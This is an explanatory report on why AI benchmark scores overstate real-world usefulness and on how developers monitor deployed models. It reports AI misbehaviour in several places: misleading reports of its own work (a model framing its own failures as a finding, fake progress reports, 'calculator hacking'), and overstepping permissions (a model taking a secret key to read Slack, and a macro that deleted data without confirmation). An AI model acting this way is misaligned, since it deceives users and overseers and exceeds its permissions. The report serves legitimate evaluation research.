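Tone has an effect too. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reported that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emoji had almost no effect of their own once the analysis accounted for tone, length and formatting.

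That same month, Meta's Llama 4 caused a dispute over style. Meta's launch announcement advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena later said that this version was customized for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer (both statements are quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the model Meta released to the public lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. When LMArena added the public model, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

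The Decoder (2025) reported that correcting for length and formatting moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so these explain a small part of the gap between second and 32nd place. Tone may explain some of the rest, and the two models may also have differed in substance.

Meta responded that it experiments with many versions. The rules did not expressly forbid customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, and Meta had labelled this one experimental. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in a later interview quoted by The Decoder that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The public model still ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

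### When a higher score means a worse model

Training a model hard against an imperfect grader can make the model worse, while picking a variant that scored well by luck only overstates its quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of this effect, for the reward models used in RLHF.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting human judgments throughout the experiment would have cost too much. The study trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict which responses this "gold" model would score higher, then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept improving.

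Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point. When the researchers generated n responses and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Responses to choose from | d | Gold score |
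|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With reinforcement learning, the formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

Early in the search, the responses that the proxy scores highest are usually better. As the search continues, it increasingly finds responses that the proxy scores too highly. Gao and colleagues showed that simple random error in the proxy would make the gains smaller than expected but would not reverse them, so the decline needs another explanation, such as errors that grow on unusual responses. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping earlier.

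These experiments used a model in place of human judges, so a developer can't use them to find where the peak lies for real people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not eliminate it.

A training score can also hide a decline for other reasons. In the *Arctic-SWE* run, the small model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% and then fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 training steps. The training reward did not reflect the drop, because the model was forgetting kinds of tasks that it no longer practiced.

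### How far do scores fall on unseen questions?

If scores were mostly inflation, they should collapse on questions that a model can't have seen. *Test of Time* (2025) describes two common checks, which are to rewrite the questions or to compare questions from before and after the end of a model's training data. Some benchmarks also keep part of their questions private. Recent results vary widely:

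| Study | Comparison | Drop on newer, private or changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| *AusClinBench* (2026) | Public and private clinical questions, 28 models | None (scores were 3.8 points higher) |
| *GIM* (2026) | Public and private reasoning questions, 47 model settings | No visible inflation |
| *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) | Data-science tasks from before and after June 2024, 16 models | 3.5% on average |
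| *MCP-Atlas* (2026) | Public and private tool-use tasks | −0.8 to 9.6 points |
| Qin and colleagues | Original and modified coding tasks, two models | 13.3 and 15.8 points |

Small gaps between scores on two sets of questions are hard to interpret because one set may be harder. *DSEffi-Bench* has only 96 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4 did 7.2 points worse on them than on the older ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 4.2 points better. Nearly every model did better on the public half of *MCP-Atlas*, which suggests that this half may be easier, but OpenAI's models gained more (8.4 points) than Anthropic's (4.8) or open models (3.8). *MCP-Atlas* treats this difference as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination.

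Other checks also show little inflation among strong models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used an older mathematics test to predict scores on the 2025 AIME, a school competition. Models released after the AIME questions came out did not score statistically significantly higher than predicted. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and concepts in a logic test. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse on the changed test, though the score of the much smaller Falcon3 10B dropped significantly.

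Strong models show signs of having seen benchmark questions before. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were better at guessing a hidden answer option on established benchmarks than on newly written ones. But this exposure doesn't necessarily inflate scores, because a model may have been able to answer a question correctly without having seen it.

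The largest drops are in coding. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, has 113 tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to limit contamination, according to Epoch AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, which VentureBeat took as a sign that older tests had overstated some models' abilities. The new tasks are also longer and harder, so this comparison doesn't measure how much of the 39% was inflation.

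Qin and colleagues' comparison is closer to a fair test, because it took 89 DeepSWE tasks and changed only their requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on the changed tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, but the result suggests that models can soon become too familiar even with a test written to avoid contamination.

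Even so, both models kept more than four fifths of their original scores, so these results don't support the claim that scores are mostly inflation. The drops are still large enough to matter to a buyer, since competing models are often only a few points apart. Private questions also can't reveal every kind of inflation. Training a model on tasks in the same format will raise its scores on both public and private questions, even if the model gets no better at the work its users need done.

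## How much test performance survives when people use the models?

Even a private test usually measures a model working alone, and performance can drop much further when a person has to work with it. In a trial of medical advice, three chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on their own, but people using the same chatbots did so in about a third. In early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, although the underlying models did well on coding tests. Studies in other settings found clear gains, and some of the disappointing results no longer hold for newer models.

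### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek care. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

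The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

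| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | significantly more often than people using a model | no significant difference from people using a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time. Participants across all four groups chose the correct course of action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

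Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the right answers were lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they received the whole scenario, a drop of about 26 points. The share of participants who included a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower. If participants had copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned, they would have done about twice as well on this measure.

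The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right, so participants who copied every suggestion would also have listed many wrong conditions. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the chatbot needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could tell them. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other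 got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Standard tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not have estimated how well people would do by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam scores. Language models playing patients did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results.

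The participants were acting out written scenarios, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take the advice more seriously. The three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which would help when people leave things out. Better medical knowledge would help much less with naming conditions, since the old models already named them correctly 95% of the time.

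Users with medical training don't necessarily benefit either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians using a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, the strongest models could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an AI evaluation organization, tested whether such models saved programmers any time.

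They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. These were large, mature projects with about 1.1 million lines of code on average and strict standards for new work. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on a given task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the change in time

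S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The developers had defined each task before the draw, so writing longer code with AI or splitting one job into several could not make them look more productive. Their times included any changes they made after others reviewed the work.

S was 0.19, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.39, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed it had taken 80. Economics experts had predicted 61 minutes, and machine learning experts 62.

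The developers were free to ignore the AI on any task where they thought it wouldn't help. If they had always judged this correctly, they could hardly have ended up slower. The slowdown therefore depends on people misjudging the tool as well as on the tool's own weaknesses. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, mixed or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six. They warned that many of the factors were specific to this setting, and that later models might well speed up the same developers.

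Later models probably have. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

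Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable because some developers and tasks are missing from it. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

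In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, for an average saving of 21.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this concern in METR's data. The overall speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. They made those forecasts before the tasks were randomly assigned, so the outcome could not have influenced them. If the missing tasks were mostly ones that developers expected AI to shorten substantially, the true speedup was probably larger than METR measured. METR thinks that AI was likely making these developers faster by early 2026, but that its data provide only very weak evidence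 about how much.

Estimates from other methods are much higher and harder to trust. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI tripled their speed, while median estimates of its effect on the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to two times. Respondents also estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the first trial, when developers wrongly believed AI was helping. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that result.

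Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied several economic models of research work to this figure, and under all of them coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Still, a doubling would be hard to reconcile with a claim that AI slows programmers down in general. The 19% slowdown is best read as a result for early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code extremely well.

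### Code that passes tests but fails review

Models can score well on coding tests yet save people little time, partly because code that works isn't necessarily finished. In a study reported by METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes) covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes go into a project. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

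The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted 68% of these, which shows that reviewers disagree or that standards have changed. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate would be 50%, meaning they accepted the model's patches half as often as the human ones.

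After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 points lower than the benchmark's scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's automatic checks would not have been accepted into the projects. Some reviewers complained about style or about code that broke the project's conventions, while others found that a patch damaged another part of the program or did not fix the original problem.

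Models with similar scores could fail for different reasons. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches now worked and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models in this area.

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found that many checks had the opposite fault and rejected correct solutions. But when METR asked its maintainers about some rejected patches, they found a valid one for only one of 27 problems. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty checks are likely to be common. The checks can therefore be too strict on hard problems while being too lenient on easy ones.

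METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. But METR also made it easier in some ways for the models' patches to pass review, by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files.

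The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the figure of one half is out of date for current models. METR found weak signs that acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. That difference shrank to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, so the trend gives no good basis for estimating the gap now.

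### Office work at Epoch AI

More recently, Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round of these tests, called the Epoch Automation Reports, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design. Each model had one attempt, no human help, and roughly the context a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account.

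Epoch graded the results against a rubric with the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% on a task would mean Epoch could safely hand that task to the model. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every result.

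The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded, hard-to-read chart even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

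In the November round, six models again failed to meet the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

Two Claude models analyzed a data center at the level of a contractor, which is a lower standard than Epoch sets for its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to save time by having a model check its own work.

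No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining set will always consist of tasks they fail. A complete failure on one of the 11 tasks also lowers the average by up to nine points. Still, these models are current, so the result can't be dismissed as outdated, as the early programming trial's can.

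Freelance projects show a similar pattern of low success and fast improvement. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt complete projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and an agent succeeds only if its result is at least as good. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% for Fable 5 in July 2026, when Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

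These tests measure whether a model can replace a worker, a much stricter standard than whether it can help one. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes what a demanding user can get by staying involved. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model's explanations of the rhythm and wording of poems also left out what Auden had written about them.

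The model fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick estimated that the finished site would have taken a person months. One enthusiast's experience with early access to the model can't establish a success rate, but it suggests that Epoch's single attempts understate how useful the same models can be to someone with the time and taste to correct them.

### Where do gains appear?

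One of the clearest gains in real work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents improved by roughly 30%, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

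The company did not introduce the tool at random, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But it covered thousands of people doing their normal jobs, and customers brought the problems, so the agents could not easily raise their output by splitting up the work. The tool used an early OpenAI GPT model, so a useful product evidently doesn't require a strong model.

Programming studies have also found gains. Becker and colleagues cite field studies, some randomized, in which measures of programmers' output rose by 14 to 51%. They are cautious about these results because the studies counted lines of code, saved changes or submitted patches, which can all increase without more work getting done. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster at building a very simple web server. That task came with automatic checks, so programmers could see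 at once whether their code was good enough.

A simple calculation helps explain why these results differ from the slowdown. Let T be the time a person needs to do a task alone, k the time it takes to make the request and check the model's output, and p the probability that the output is good enough. If it isn't, the person starts again from scratch. The average time with AI is

k + (1 − p)·T

which is less than T only when p is greater than k/T. Suppose that p is 50% and k is 12 minutes. Someone who would need 60 minutes alone takes 42 minutes on average with AI and saves 30% of the time. An expert who needs only 20 minutes alone takes 22 with AI and is 10% slower, although the model is equally reliable for both.

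METR's first trial had most of the conditions for a loss. The developers already knew the code, so T was small for work of that difficulty, and the projects' high standards made checking slow and success less likely. Checking is faster in customer support, where an agent can read a suggested reply in seconds. The assistant can also see the customer's messages, so the agent doesn't have to describe the problem to it, whereas participants in the medical trial did.

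The same reasoning suggests why beginners often gain the most, but only when they can tell a good result from a bad one. A new support agent can usually see whether a suggested reply fits the customer's question, but participants in the medical trial could not tell which of two or three suggested conditions was right. The formula doesn't cover people who accept a bad result without noticing, who may spend little time using the model and still end up worse off.

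As newer models raise p, more tasks become worth delegating, such as Epoch's basic charts. Checking may become the largest part of the work, and the person who saves time by delegating isn't always the one who does the checking. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per submitted change had all grown several times faster than their output.

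## How do developers find faults in real use that their tests missed?

Trials with real people take months and cover only tasks that researchers chose in advance. After release, users bring other tasks, which can reveal faults that no test was designed to find. Developers can monitor use for these faults, change the model or its tests, and release again. This cycle is called the deployment feedback loop.

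### OpenAI's argument for learning from customers

The August 2022 post that mentioned complaints about creativity also explained why OpenAI valued its customers' reports. Customers used the API for a very diverse set of tasks that they were "willing to pay money for", so their experience showed how well alignment methods worked in real use. The post doesn't explain why payment matters, but people who pay for a result are probably more likely to check it, and to complain or leave if it's poor.

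However, customers can only report faults they recognize. OpenAI thought most tasks on its API in 2022 were fairly easy for people to judge, but warned that this would change as models took on harder work. A customer can tell that a story is dull but may miss a subtle flaw in a large program.

According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for risks such as misleading political content and malware. Once GPT-3 was in real use, OpenAI caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse it for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. The company had not foreseen some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

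As a precaution, OpenAI had limited the length of outputs, because people running past influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

Publicly available safety benchmarks had not prepared OpenAI for the misuse it saw. Some used multiple-choice questions, which don't test what a model writes. Others covered a single issue, such as gender bias about occupations, or grouped every problem under toxicity. Their prompts also differed in style from real requests. In response, OpenAI built its own measures of toxicity and its own classifiers for content that broke its rules. The post shows that the company was surprised, but it doesn't give figures for how common each kind of misuse was.

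### Why rare faults need so many conversations

Suppose a fault occurs in a share q of conversations, and a test contains n prompts drawn from the same kind of use. The chance that the fault appears at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and the expected number of cases is nq. For a fault that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, the formula gives these results:

| Conversations | Chance of at least one case | Expected cases |
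|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 100 |

A test with 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss a very rare fault, while a popular chatbot will produce it repeatedly. If a fault occurs in a fraction q of conversations, a tester needs about 3/q conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

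The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real use. A developer who already suspects a fault can write prompts that provoke it, and may find it within a few dozen attempts. Large amounts of real use are most valuable for finding faults that nobody suspected. But someone still has to find the 100 bad conversations among 10 million, which is too many for any team to read.

### Using the user's mood as a clue

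Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes one way that OpenAI narrows the search for faults. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, look for those in which the user's mood gets worse, and consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change. If so, the judge explains the fault, quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. The judges then group and summarize similar findings so that researchers can compare the typical faults of different models.

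Nobody has to tell the judges which faults to look for. The mood only decides which conversations deserve a closer look, and Sheahan stresses that it is not a training goal. (A model that learns to keep users happy may learn to flatter them, as a version of GPT-4o did in 2025.)

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Mood is therefore a useful but fairly weak clue. Suppose the mood worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. A search that relied on mood alone would find two violations and miss nine, including any false answer that left the user satisfied.

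Several of the faults the judges found would be hard to catch with an ordinary test. One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently gave the magnitude and location of a different, weaker earthquake, taken from outdated sources. The user questioned the answer several times, but ChatGPT repeated it and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. A fixed set of questions can't easily reproduce this, because the right answer depended on something that had only just happened.

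In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do background work. The user waited for hours, asked it to hurry, and asked where the work was. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do the job. A labeler who saw any one of those reports alone might have thought it was fine.

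A third user asked for an Excel macro that would delete certain data. The wording left it unclear whether the macro should clear particular cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that removed whole rows without first making a backup or asking for confirmation. The user ran it and reported that it had deleted all their data. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's reply.

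The method sometimes finds a fault for the wrong reason. In a case Sheahan calls a fortunate catch, a user asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because it misclassified the distress described in the messages as the user's own.

### How reliable are the judges?

A judge can fail by raising false alarms or by missing real faults. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

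F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge needs both high precision and high recall to score well. One that flags every conversation has perfect recall but poor precision, and one that flags only the most blatant case is precise but misses the other faults.

To measure this, Sheahan built a test set from real conversations and from people's attempts to make the models misbehave. Judges also rated the severity of each fault from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared these ratings with those of human experts. F1 scores rose with each newer OpenAI model, from o1 to o3 to GPT-5, and the severity ratings improved in the same order. Most of the gain in F1 came from better recall. Sheahan concludes that models from only a year earlier were not capable enough for this kind of audit.

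The test set contained more faulty conversations than real use does, which makes precision look better than it would be in practice. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. If half the conversations contain a fault, 94% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, about 14% are correct, and researchers will spend most of their time on false alarms. Grouping the findings should help, since a fault that appears in many conversations is less likely to be one judge's mistake.

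As a further check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only the text of conversations. They found that GPT-5's faults more often concerned its tone, which was less colloquial than GPT-4o's, but that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. They also found that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5 and was more honest and accurate. These findings matched complaints on social media and OpenAI's release notes. This shows that the judges can recover known differences between models, but finding unknown ones is harder.

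Developers are still working out how to choose which conversations to examine. OpenAI has announced LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

### Tests built from real conversations

Once developers have found a fault, they can turn the conversation where it occurred into a test for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on that model's safety tests, describes a test that uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did both less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

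Such tests show whether a new model still has old faults, but not how common those faults are in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns about this for its "challenging prompts", which come from cases earlier models handled badly. A model that fails 10% of them may fail a far smaller share of ordinary requests.

OpenAI began replaying ordinary conversations through models it had not yet released, to estimate how common a fault would be. Its researchers described an early version of this method, called "production evaluations", in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a later version in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked users' messages at random from recent conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write a reply to replace the old model's. AI judges searched the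 new replies for new faults and counted known ones. The researchers used the counts as forecasts, which they checked after release by having the same judges count the faults in real use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of fault, including hateful content, invented facts and lies about tools. Its forecasts of fault rates were usually fairly close. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a fault's true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7.

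These examples compare the replay method with challenging prompts. The first two numerical columns give faults per 100,000 responses, and the last gives the share of challenging prompts that produced an unsafe response.

| Fault and change of model | Real use | Replay | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
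| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

Replay and the challenging prompts both correctly predicted the rise in hateful content, and both were wrong about sexual content. The challenging prompts also predicted an increase in violent wrongdoing, but it became much rarer. Of the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the challenging prompts in seven. When smaller changes were included, replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

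For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. This forecast was harder to beat. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the frequency of faults changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

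The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have matched the rates in real use, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Changes in what users asked mattered less and would have put forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

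Replay can also reveal new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. The researchers know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, so the only evidence that replay can find unknown faults is one fairly common example, which they found in hindsight.

The GPT-5.4 test also calls for some caution. The researchers improved their method and revised their forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected an error that had made the forecasts from challenging prompts look worse than they were. The correction reduced replay's advantage over them, and the researchers no longer treat that comparison as a confirmatory test.

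### What replay can and can't measure

Replay makes tests harder for a model to detect. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests correctly, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

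The method can still miss rare faults. OpenAI does not expect it to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 of 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard for ruling out new kinds of fault in GPT-5.4's real conversations, assuming that they would notice one only if it appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 responses. On that basis, they could rule out new faults that occurred in more than about 1 of 35,000 responses, but not rarer ones. To find those, developers still need to write prompts meant to provoke them.

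The 20 categories also concern safety and honesty more than usefulness. OpenAI notes that developers could use replay to forecast any property of a model's responses, so they could also count dull stories. To measure output diversity, they would need several replies to each conversation instead of one.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that may have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and past tool responses. An AI judge then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them,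 which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used this approach on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same tasks. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

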